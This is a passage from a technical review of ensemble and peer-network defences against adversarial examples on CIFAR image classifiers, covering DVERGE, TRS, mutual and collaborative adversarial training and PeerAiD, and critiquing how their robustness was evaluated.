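| Training | Clean | Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 | Transfer attack, ε = 0.09 |
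|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| With GAL | 82.4% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training with GAL | 80.5% | 66.9% | 55.4% |

GAL helped considerably at the smaller budget but not at all at the larger one, where the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss at the edge of the budget. Ensemble adversarial training did better at both budgets with about the same clean accuracy. Adding GAL to it helped further, and helped more at ε = 0.09, so the penalty seems to work better on networks that already resist some perturbations.

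### The 2020 re-evaluation

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defences from leading conferences, including ADP. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but the new attacks still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences.

The original paper on ADP tested many attacks, but two of its results looked odd. At ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was more accurate than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%), which would be surprising for a method that doesn't train on adversarial examples. An iterative attack that started from the original image also tended to be more effective than PGD, which differs only in its starting point. Both results suggested that the attacks had stopped before finding the most damaging perturbations.

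The strongest ensemble had a claimed accuracy of 48.4% at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The attack used to test it took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original image, it could therefore move a pixel to the edge of the budget only if that pixel's gradient kept the same sign at every step. Tramèr and colleagues took the released networks and corrected the test one change at a time.

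| Change to the test, added to those above | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with that attack | 0% |

Most of the fall came from running PGD for long enough to finish its search. The training loss has no term that obviously encourages gradient masking, and the gradients did lead to successful perturbations in these longer runs. Three of the attacks in the original evaluation were also close variants of PGD, so if one stopped too early, the others probably would too, and their agreement added little evidence of robustness. Unlike PGD, the attack that fooled the last images starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original.

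A third ensemble defence, by Verma and Swami (2019), did almost as badly. Each of its networks answers a different yes-or-no question about the class, and the combined answers form a code that identifies it. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, but an attack by Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to under 5%. They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which should have cast doubt on the evaluation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

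Tramèr and colleagues claim only that a defence needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support it, not that diversity is worthless. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites their results as evidence of a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence. It describes adversarial training as still robust in tests, but notes that the method scales poorly with model size, lowers clean accuracy and doesn't protect against other kinds of perturbation.

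### DVERGE: exchanging weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued in *DVERGE* that differences in sub-models' wrong answers or gradients do not measure what an attacker exploits. In their tests, 60% to 70% of adversarial examples still transferred between ADP's sub-models at ε = 0.03. In a three-network GAL ensemble, more than 80% transferred between two of the networks. DVERGE instead extracts the non-robust features that each sub-model has learned and trains the other sub-models not to rely on them.

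The extraction starts with two unrelated training images, a source $x_s$ and a target x. It looks for an image close to the source that produces the same response as the target in hidden layer l of sub-model j:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

If the source shows a dog and the target a cat, the result still looks like a dog to a person, but sub-model j responds to it much as it does to the cat. The change must therefore consist of features that sub-model j associates with the cat but a person barely notices. If another sub-model also classifies the result as a cat, the two share that weakness.

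Yang and colleagues first considered maximising the other sub-models' loss on the label "cat". That loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. They train the others to answer "dog" instead, which is a well-defined goal and also teaches them to classify the source image correctly. The procedure is:

1. Train all the sub-models on clean images.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, choose a hidden layer at random.
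3. For each batch, draw a second batch of source images and make altered images on every sub-model.
4. Update each sub-model in turn on the images made from all the others, with the source images' labels.

Sub-model i therefore minimises

$$\sum_{j \ne i} L(\theta_i, x'_j, y_s)$$

The sum leaves out sub-model i's own images, so a sub-model can resist the others' images by switching to different non-robust features. DVERGE encourages this switch, which was a drawback in simultaneous training. An ensemble can keep non-robust features, and the clean accuracy they bring, as long as its members use different ones.

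### What DVERGE achieved

DVERGE reduced transfer between the sub-models of a three-network ensemble to 3–6%. Yang and colleagues then attacked whole ensembles of 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. For the transfer test, they used ordinary ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The white-box attack was 50-step PGD with five random starts. The table gives accuracies for ensembles of eight sub-models.

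| Training | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

Against transfer attacks, DVERGE's accuracy came within ten percentage points of adversarial training's, and its clean accuracy was almost twelve points higher. Under white-box attacks at ε = 0.03, its accuracy was only 10.7%, or 2.2% with three sub-models. Yang and colleagues expected this because the method spreads weaknesses among the sub-models without removing them. An attacker who can see all the sub-models can look for a perturbation that combines their weaknesses, as in the three-network vote.

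ADP's 12.7% at ε = 0.01 is well below the original claim of 48.4%. Its white-box accuracy was also higher than its transfer accuracy at ε = 0.03, which Yang and colleagues considered a possible sign of gradient masking. To check their own ensembles for the problem that had undermined ADP's first evaluation, they ran attacks with up to 20 times as many steps, and white-box accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points.

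The transfer results depend on which surrogate the attacker uses. When Yang and colleagues made the adversarial examples on separately trained DVERGE ensembles, the eight-network ensemble's accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. An attacker would need to know the defence and train copies of it to do this. The result suggests that separate DVERGE ensembles have similar sets of weaknesses, even though the sub-models within each ensemble have different weaknesses.

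It's also unclear how much of the robustness came from diversity. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues always used the same hidden layer instead of choosing one at random. With later layers, adversarial examples transferred less between sub-models, but the ensembles were less robust. Accuracy under transfer attack at ε = 0.03 was 32.8% when they used the end of the third block, compared with 50.7% for the end of the first. The sub-models trained with early layers were more robust individually, which evidently helped the ensembles more than the lower transfer from later layers did.

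To resist white-box attacks, Yang and colleagues added adversarial training to each sub-model's loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{j \ne i} L(\theta_i, x'_j, y_s) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta_i, x_s + \delta, y_s)$$

Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination with λ = 1 raised the eight-network ensemble's clean accuracy by 5.6 points and its transfer accuracy at ε = 0.03 by 1.9 points. White-box accuracy at the same ε fell by 8.1 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, since the capacity a sub-model uses to learn diverse non-robust features is unavailable for robust ones. The comparison isn't quite exact, because they computed adversarial examples on the whole ensemble for adversarial training alone but on each sub-model for the combined method.

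DVERGE also takes about as long as adversarial training. It took 10.5 hours to train a three-network ensemble, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

### Why different gradients also need smoothness

GAL and DVERGE have the same aim but different results. *TRS* (2021) offers an explanation that applies to gradient methods in general. If the loss curves sharply, two networks' gradients can be perpendicular at the image but point the same way a short distance from it, where the attacker will be after a few steps.

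The paper makes this precise with upper and lower bounds on transfer. It calls a network β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes the loss gradient by at most βd. For a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε that aims for a chosen wrong class, the probability that it fools both networks F and G is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

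The numerator contains the two networks' average losses on clean data. In the denominator, $\ell_{min}$ is the lowest loss for the chosen wrong class across both networks and all clean images, B is the largest possible gradient, and $\bar{S}$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients at any input. The bound applies only if ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

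Lower similarity reduces the bound only slightly. If the gradients change from identical ($\bar{S}$ = 1) to perpendicular ($\bar{S}$ = 0), the factor in brackets falls from 2 to about 1.71. Halving B halves the whole term, and a smaller β reduces the last term. The similarity also has to be low everywhere, but GAL controls it only at the training images.

The theorem uses a Euclidean budget, so it doesn't conflict with the three-network example, in which linear networks with perpendicular gradients failed under an ℓ∞ budget. Most of the paper's tests also use ℓ∞, so the bound is less directly relevant to them.

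TRS, short for Transferability Reduced Smooth training, adds two penalties for each pair of networks:

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos(\nabla_x L_F, \nabla_x L_G)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \delta}\left(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L_G\|_2\right)$$

The first penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine between the networks' gradients, so it is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. For two networks, GAL instead favours opposite gradients, which, according to the paper, make the networks contradict each other. The second penalty reduces the gradients at the point near each image where a search finds them largest. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack.

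| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, 50 steps, ε = 0.01 | PGD, 50 steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, similarity penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, gradient size penalised only at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With the similarity penalty alone, the ensemble had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD at half the budget. Separating the gradients had made them useless to an attack that takes a single long step, but adversarial examples remained nearby. Smoothness helped little unless it extended over the surrounding region, which agrees with the theory.

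TRS did better than DVERGE under PGD, though its 15.1% accuracy at ε = 0.02 is still low. Yang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained three-network ensemble that kept 59.2% accuracy at the same ε, but its clean accuracy was lower than that of their diversity methods. The smoothness penalty also makes each network more robust by itself, and its search for the worst nearby point resembles the inner search of adversarial training. According to the paper, this penalty contributed slightly more to the ensemble's robustness than the similarity penalty.

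### When two networks make fewer errors than one

*LOTOS* (2024) notes that more recent work has added adversarial training to earlier ensemble methods. In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, an ensemble can still help when its members are already robust.

Adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, which makes it harder to separate images that are very similar but belong to different classes. Deng and Mu call two such images an ambiguous pair if they are closer than a threshold that depends on the networks' curvature and weights. Their theorem covers multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit connects to all the units in the next layer. It states that an ensemble of two networks makes fewer errors than a single network, on average over ambiguous pairs and over networks that meet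 the theorem's assumptions. The ensemble can use either the average or the maximum of the two networks' probabilities.

The theorem requires bounds on a quantity computed from each network's weights and on the curvature of its loss, which adversarial training tends to limit. Its most important assumption is that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one image of the pair correctly with a confidence of at least 0.5 + 1/J and wrongly assigns the other image to the same class with a confidence no higher than that. The constant J is greater than 2 and also helps to set the distance threshold. The theorem also requires the probabilities of the remaining classes to be small.

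An example with two classes shows why this helps. Suppose network 1 gives an image of a cat a 0.8 probability of being a cat, but gives a similar image of a dog a 0.55 probability of being a cat. Network 2 makes the opposite mistake, giving the dog a 0.8 probability of being a dog and the cat a 0.55 probability of being a dog. Each network misclassifies one image, but the average probability of the correct class is (0.8 + 0.45)/2 = 0.625 for both images. The ensemble classifies both correctly because each network is more confident in its correct answer than in its wrong one.

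The gain depends on the networks sometimes making opposite mistakes, and the theorem doesn't give its size. The theorem also compares errors on fixed images. A white-box attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the ensemble and can look for one that makes both networks confidently wrong, a case that the theorem's confidence assumption excludes. The theorem therefore gives a reason to combine robust networks but doesn't guarantee robust accuracy.

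Deng and Mu used the analysis to design interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), which they add to an existing ensemble defence. iGAT makes adversarial examples that are difficult for the whole ensemble and distributes them among the sub-models using a probabilistic rule, so that each sub-model specialises to some extent. It also adds a penalty that targets the sub-models' most severe weaknesses, because one sub-model that fails badly can make the combined prediction wrong. They applied iGAT to four earlier methods and report improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under white-box and black-box attacks, though the typical gain was smaller.

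### Training the sub-model with the deciding vote

In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) return to the three-network vote. If sub-models b and c disagree about an image, sub-model a effectively has the deciding vote, so their method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), gives that image more weight in a's training. Unlike the ensemble adversarial training of 2017, CEAT trains every sub-model on PGD examples computed against the whole ensemble.

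Sub-model a's loss for an image x, its adversarial version $\tilde{x}$ and the label y is

$$L = L_{ce}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\,e^{\lambda|h_b(x) - h_c(x)|}\,\|f_a(x) - y\|^2 + \mu\,e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde{x}) - h_c(\tilde{x})|}\,\|f_a(\tilde{x}) - f_a(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the adversarial example. The second pulls the prediction for the clean image towards the correct label, and the third pulls the adversarial prediction towards the clean one. Here $f_a$ is a's list of probabilities, and $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities b and c assign to the correct class. If b and c agree, each exponential is 1. If their probabilities differ by 0.5 and μ = 5, the exponential in the third term is about 12.

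Li and colleagues compared CEAT with six earlier methods, using three 20-layer ResNets and an attack budget of 0.031. The baselines were ADP, GAL, TRS, DVERGE, LAFED (which diversifies the sub-models' hidden features) and FASTEN (which reuses information from earlier stages of training). All the baselines included adversarial training, so their robust accuracies are far higher than those of the original diversity methods.

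| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% | 15.81% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% | 15.96% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% | 18.11% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% | 18.88% |
| LAFED | 86.94% | 49.24% | 46.04% | 21.53% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% | 51.44% | 47.71% | 22.32% |
| CEAT, λ = 5, μ = 1 | 89.14% | 52.07% | 46.74% | 24.16% |
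| CEAT, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% | 27.72% |

With μ = 5, CEAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.8 points higher than FASTEN's under PGD, but only 4.0 points higher under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues also found that raising μ increased accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack, so the PGD results overstate the improvement. With λ = 5, CEAT had the highest clean accuracy in the comparison, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was a point below FASTEN's. Adding a fourth sub-model raised CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.75% to 53.16%.

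CEAT kept most of its lead over the baselines without the collaboration. When Li and colleagues removed both added terms, leaving only cross-entropy on examples computed against the ensemble, accuracy under PGD was still 56.36%, about five points above FASTEN. Restoring both terms added 2.9 points. The exponential weights, the only part of the loss that depends on disagreement between peers, accounted for less than one point in each of the two comparisons that isolate them.

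Li and colleagues also added CEAT's extra terms to each of the six baselines, which raised AutoAttack accuracy by between 0.9 points for FASTEN and 9.5 for GAL. None of the improved baselines exceeded 52.57% under PGD, almost four points below the ensemble with no added terms. Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of training examples and optimisers contributes to this gap. ADP, GAL and TRS update all the sub-models with one shared optimiser, while DVERGE, LAFED and FASTEN compute adversarial examples on each sub-model and so neglect the weaknesses of the ensemble as a whole. Li and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for the ensemble without added terms, so its lead might be smaller under that stronger test.

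## 2020 to 2026: peer networks as teachers

An ensemble must run all its networks at test time. From 2020, several groups instead used a second network only during training, as a source of target probabilities, so each defended network could run alone afterwards. The defended network trains on adversarial examples computed against itself, as in standard adversarial training. This avoids the main weakness of networks trained only on a peer's examples, which gained little resistance to attacks on themselves. Under AutoAttack, these methods beat earlier ones by between a fraction of a percentage point and about two and a half points. Under PGD, the gains were sometimes much larger.

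### Target probabilities in place of labels

In knowledge distillation, the usual measure of the mismatch between a student network's probabilities and its teacher's is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to class k. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and large when the student assigns a low probability to a class that has a high probability under the teacher.

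Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, applied distillation to a pair of networks that learn together. A robust network G trains on adversarial examples, and an ordinary network F trains on clean images. The loss for G is

$$L_G = (1-\alpha)\,L_{CE}\big(G(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \alpha\,D_{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,G(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $L_{CE}$ is cross-entropy. The attack chooses δ to maximise all of $L_G$, so it looks for points where G is wrong and also disagrees with F. The loss for F has the same form, with cross-entropy on the clean image and a term that draws F's prediction towards G's.

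Minimising $L_G$ trains G on a blended label, because $L_G$ equals the cross-entropy of G's prediction against the target $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha F(x)$, apart from a term that doesn't depend on G. Suppose an image shows a cat, and F gives it probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. With α = 0.9, the value Arani and colleagues chose, G's target is 0.73 for cat, 0.225 for dog and 0.045 for truck. This target contains information about which classes look alike, and it no longer pushes G towards complete certainty.

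The correct label still matters. Robust accuracy rose with α up to 0.9, but at α = 1, which removes the labels, both networks had 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 53.73% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 47.67% for standard adversarial training and 52.15% for TRADES. TRADES, a single-network method from 2019, trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the network's clean and adversarial predictions. On a larger network, the concurrent method led TRADES by 1.42 points under 20 steps of PGD, but under 100 steps it kept 50.66% accuracy and TRADES kept 50.73%.

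### Mutual adversarial training

Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, objected to using an ordinary network as the teacher. Ordinary and robust networks learn different features, so aligning them might weaken the robust one. A fixed robust teacher, meanwhile, can't improve as the student does. Their method, MAT, therefore trains two robust networks together, each teaching the other.

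The loss for network 1 has two parts:

$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)\,L_C\big(p_1(x_1'),\,y\big) + \alpha\,D_{KL}\big(p_2(x)\,\|\,p_1(x_1')\big)$$

Here $x_1'$ is an adversarial example computed on network 1, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities. Network 2 receives the clean image x, because the adversarial one might mislead it. The loss for network 2 swaps the roles. For classification, MAT borrows a loss from MART, an earlier single-network method that pays special attention to misclassified images:

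$$L_C(p,y) = -\log p_y - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k\big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises the most likely wrong class. Each training update takes four steps:

1. Run a ten-step PGD attack on each network to make its own adversarial version of the batch.
2. Compute both networks' probabilities for the clean images.
3. Compute each network's loss from its own adversarial images, the correct labels and its peer's clean-image probabilities.
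4. Add the two losses and update both networks to lower the sum.

Network 2's loss uses network 1's clean prediction as a target. The published algorithm updates both networks on the sum of their losses, so it also pulls network 1's clean prediction towards network 2's adversarial one. Each divergence term therefore changes the predictions of both networks.

MAT extends to more than two networks by averaging the divergence over all of a network's peers. The main experiments use two networks, with α = 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on CIFAR-100.

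### The gap between PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column is each network's accuracy under PGD minus its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, in percentage points.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.21% | 63.95% | 49.52% | 49.47% | 0.05 |
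| TRADES | 81.48% | 62.60% | 52.26% | 49.92% | 2.34 |
| MART | 83.07% | 65.81% | 53.47% | 50.03% | 3.44 |
| MAT, network 1 | 81.22% | 66.53% | 57.17% | 51.54% | 5.63 |
| MAT, network 2 | 81.91% | 66.45% | 56.30% | 51.12% | 5.18 |

Compared with standard adversarial training, MAT's first network gained 7.65 points under PGD but only 2.07 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. MART is a better baseline for judging the peer's contribution, because MAT uses MART's classification loss. Against MART, the gains were 3.70 points under PGD and 1.51 under Carlini-Wagner. This comparison still doesn't isolate the peer's effect, because MAT leaves out MART's regularisation term.

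The two attacks were equally strong against the standard network but not against the others, probably because they optimise different objectives. PGD on cross-entropy lowers the probability of the correct class, which can mean raising several wrong classes at once. The Carlini-Wagner attack works on raising one wrong class above the correct one, which is enough for a misclassification. If training leaves probability spread over many classes, PGD pushes the input towards several of them at once and can miss perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack finds.

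Measurements by Arani and colleagues fit this explanation. They calculated the average entropy of a ResNet-18's predictions on CIFAR-10. Entropy is higher when the network spreads probability more evenly across the classes. It was 0.42 after standard adversarial training, 1.68 after TRADES and 1.80 after their own method. They did not measure MAT, but it too trains on softened targets.

Liu and colleagues checked for gradient masking by comparing attacks. PGD did more damage than FGSM, and white-box attacks did more than transfer attacks. For example, MAT's first network kept 57.16% accuracy on PGD examples computed on itself, and 62.50% to 63.49% on examples from four other robust networks. A 1,000-step PGD attack left almost the same accuracy as a 100-step one (57.13%).

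These results make severe masking unlikely, but they all come from FGSM or PGD, so they could not show whether an attack with a different objective would lower accuracy by another five points. Liu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which searches using the gaps between class scores and would probably have reduced accuracy below the 51.54% measured under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

With the larger WideResNet-34-10, MAT's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 55.65%, compared with 54.36% for TRADES, the best baseline. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, MAT led MART by only about 0.6 points, though its clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher.

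MAT's CIFAR-100 comparison with adversarial concurrent training appears to contain an error. It lists 27.32% accuracy under 100-step PGD for a ResNet-18, but Arani and colleagues reported that figure for a larger network. Their ResNet-18 reached 29.74%, and using that figure reduces MAT's lead from 5.2 points to 2.8.

### Fixed and learning teachers

Liu and colleagues tested whether the teacher needs to keep learning by training ResNet-18 students with four kinds of teacher. The teacher was either robust or ordinary, and either fixed or learning alongside the student. Students of ordinary teachers had higher clean accuracy but lower accuracy under 100-step PGD than students of robust teachers. Of the two robust teachers, the one that kept learning gave its student better robust accuracy.

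Liu and colleagues attribute this to positive feedback, in which a more robust student becomes a better teacher for its peer. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because a learning teacher, unlike a fixed one, gives different probabilities for the same image as training proceeds, and that variation alone could act as a regulariser. The robust accuracies were also measured with PGD, which overstated MAT's other gains.

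In their experiments with several kinds of perturbation, three specialist networks each learned to resist attacks limited by a different measure of distance: the largest pixel change, the Euclidean distance or the total change over all pixels (the ℓ1 norm). A generalist network then learned from all three teachers. Its loss on each kind of attack used the probabilities from the corresponding specialist.

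When training used only the most damaging of the three attacks on each image, the generalist reached 48.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the union of all the test attacks, compared with 34.9% for a network trained the same way without specialists. Specialists helped much less with a stronger single-network method, which combines the three kinds of perturbation in one attack. That method reached 47.0% alone and 47.7% with specialists.

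### CAT: peers trained by different methods

In MAT, both networks use the same training method. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) observed that networks trained by different methods succeed on different images, even when their overall accuracy is similar. Two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, disagreed on 22.54% of predictions. Their method, collaborative adversarial training (CAT), therefore pairs two networks trained by different methods.

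Let u be an adversarial example computed on network f, and v one computed on network g. Both networks process both examples. If f uses standard adversarial training and g uses TRADES, their losses are

$$L_f = \alpha L_{AT} + (1-\alpha)\,D_{KL}\big(f(u),\,\hat g(u)\big)$$

$$L_g = \alpha L_{TRADES} + (1-\alpha)\,D_{KL}\big(g(v),\,\hat f(v)\big)$$

The hats mark predictions that CAT holds constant, so updating a network doesn't change it to suit its peer. With α = 0.05, the peer's predictions have 95% of the weight.

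Unlike MAT, CAT gives the peer the perturbed image. This is riskier because the perturbation may also fool the peer, but the peer is still more likely to be right than the network under attack. Each of MAT's two networks, for instance, was about 64% accurate on adversarial examples made against the other, but only about 57% accurate on those made against itself.

The CAT results include several controls and accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. ALP is adversarial logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues' method of training a network to give similar scores to clean and adversarial versions of the same example. For each group of networks trained together, the table shows the one with the highest AutoAttack accuracy.

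| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one network | 82.82% | 51.76% | 47.55% |
| TRADES, one network | 83.17% | 52.63% | 49.21% |
| ALP, one network | 83.85% | 51.88% | 48.48% |
| One network, two kinds of attack | 82.09% | 52.48% | 48.06% |
| CAT, standard and ALP | 85.21% | 53.02% | 49.96% |
| CAT, TRADES twice | 81.94% | 54.19% | 50.30% |
| CAT, standard and TRADES | 83.55% | 54.52% | 50.86% |
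| CAT, TRADES and ALP | 83.91% | 54.44% | 51.02% |
| CAT, all three methods | 84.29% | 55.04% | 51.74% |

The pair using TRADES and ALP gained 1.81 points over TRADES alone under both PGD and AutoAttack, so testing with PGD did not exaggerate the improvement. On CIFAR-100, however, the gain over the best single network fell from 4.05 points under PGD to 2.29 under AutoAttack.

Adding a second network that also used TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.09 points, and switching one of the two to ALP added another 0.72. Having a peer therefore seems to have mattered more than having one trained with a different method. The two TRADES networks had about 1.2 points lower clean accuracy than TRADES alone, so they may have given up some clean accuracy for robustness, while the mixed pair improved on both measures.

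Liu and colleagues conclude from PGD results for three pairs of methods that networks become more robust the more the two methods' predictions differ. Under AutoAttack, however, TRADES with ALP did slightly better than TRADES with standard training, even though the second pair's predictions differ more. Two networks that both used TRADES also did better than standard training with ALP, so the choice of methods may matter more than the difference between them.

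Collaboration also reduced robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks during training and then falls. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, AutoAttack accuracy fell 6.0 points for standard training, 2.2 for TRADES and 1.7 for the network paired with ALP. The figures in the table come from each network's best checkpoint, chosen by its PGD accuracy on the test images.

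Liu and colleagues also paired a ResNet-18 with the larger WideResNet-34-10 to compare CAT with distillation from a fixed teacher of that size. With CAT, the ResNet-18 reached 51.72% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 51.49% for RSLAD, which uses a fixed robust teacher's probabilities as the student's targets. Any advantage of a learning teacher over a fixed one was very small here.

### PeerAiD: a peer that specialises in the student's examples

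A fixed robust teacher has learned to resist attacks on itself, but during distillation it may have to classify adversarial examples computed on the student. In *PeerAiD*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024) found that the teacher's accuracy on those examples fell as the student became more robust. They replaced the teacher with a peer that starts from random parameters and trains only on the student's current adversarial examples. The student also trains on these examples, so the method attacks only one network.

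The attack looks for the perturbed image $\tilde{x}$ that takes the student's prediction S furthest from the peer's prediction P for the clean image:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\tilde{x}} D_{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,S(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Both networks then learn from $x^*$:

$$L_{peer} = \gamma_1 L_{CE}\big(P(x^*),y\big) + \gamma_2 D_{KL}\big(S(x^*)\,\|\,P(x^*)\big)$$

$$L_{student} = \lambda_1 L_{CE}\big(S(x^*),y\big) + \lambda_2 D_{KL}\big(P(x^*)\,\|\,S(x^*)\big) + \lambda_3 D_{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,S(x^*)\big)$$

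These formulas leave out a temperature setting that smooths the probabilities. The student's loss combines the correct label, the peer's prediction for the adversarial example, and the student's own prediction for the clean image. The third part closely resembles the penalty in TRADES.

The resulting peer is highly specialised. The table compares it with two pretrained teachers under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. All three are ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100.

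| Teacher | Clean | Examples from the student | Examples from itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerAiD's peer | 75.63% | 69.19% | 0.00% |
| Pretrained robust teacher | 57.30% | 39.46% | 24.15% |
| Pretrained ordinary teacher | 75.48% | 43.05% | 0.00% |

The peer classified 69.19% of the student's adversarial examples correctly but none of those computed on the peer itself. It resembles network B in the earlier linear example, which cancelled A's attack without becoming more robust. The peer's clean accuracy was as high as an ordinary network's, so learning to resist one other network evidently did not reduce it, although standard adversarial training usually does.

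The peer's internal representations show the same specialisation. Just before the final classification step, its representations of clean images and of adversarial versions computed on the student had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. The similarity was only 0.35 when the adversarial versions were computed on the peer itself. For the pretrained robust teacher, it was about 0.96 in both cases.

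### Why a peer with no robustness can teach

A teacher only needs to be right about the images for which the student uses its answers. In PeerAiD, these are clean images and the student's adversarial examples, and the peer was far more accurate than the robust teacher on both. Nobody attacks the peer during training, so its weakness to attacks on itself doesn't affect its answers. After training, the defender uses only the student.

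However, the student barely used the peer's predictions on adversarial examples. Jung and colleagues set the weight on these predictions, λ₂, to 0 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, λ₂ was 0.035, compared with a weight of 35 on the correct label. On the two CIFAR datasets, the peer's 69.19% accuracy on the student's examples therefore could not help the student directly. The peer influenced the student only by setting the target that the attack moves away from.

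With this target, the attack raises the student's cross-entropy against the peer's probabilities rather than against the correct label. If the peer gives an image 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, lowering the student's probability for both classes raises the loss. The attack therefore tends to push the student towards a class to which the peer gives little probability, such as truck, instead of the nearest wrong answer. Training against these perturbations may discourage larger errors.

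The effect depends on the peer being uncertain. When the peer classifies a training image correctly with near certainty, the target is almost the same as the correct label, so the attack is almost ordinary PGD. The improvement might then come mostly from the rest of the student's loss. Jung and colleagues compare different teachers, but they don't report results for a student trained with the same loss and attacks that use the correct label. That comparison would show how much the peer adds.

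Their comparison of teachers is also hard to interpret. Students had 29.69% accuracy under PGD with the specialised peer, 24.48% with the pretrained robust teacher and 14.39% with the ordinary teacher. An ordinary network's predictions for its own training images are usually close to the correct labels, so with λ₂ = 0 the ordinary teacher's student should have done about as well as with standard adversarial training, which gave 24.15%. Its much lower accuracy suggests that this comparison used different loss weights, in which case it doesn't isolate the effect of the attack target.

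### PeerAiD under AutoAttack

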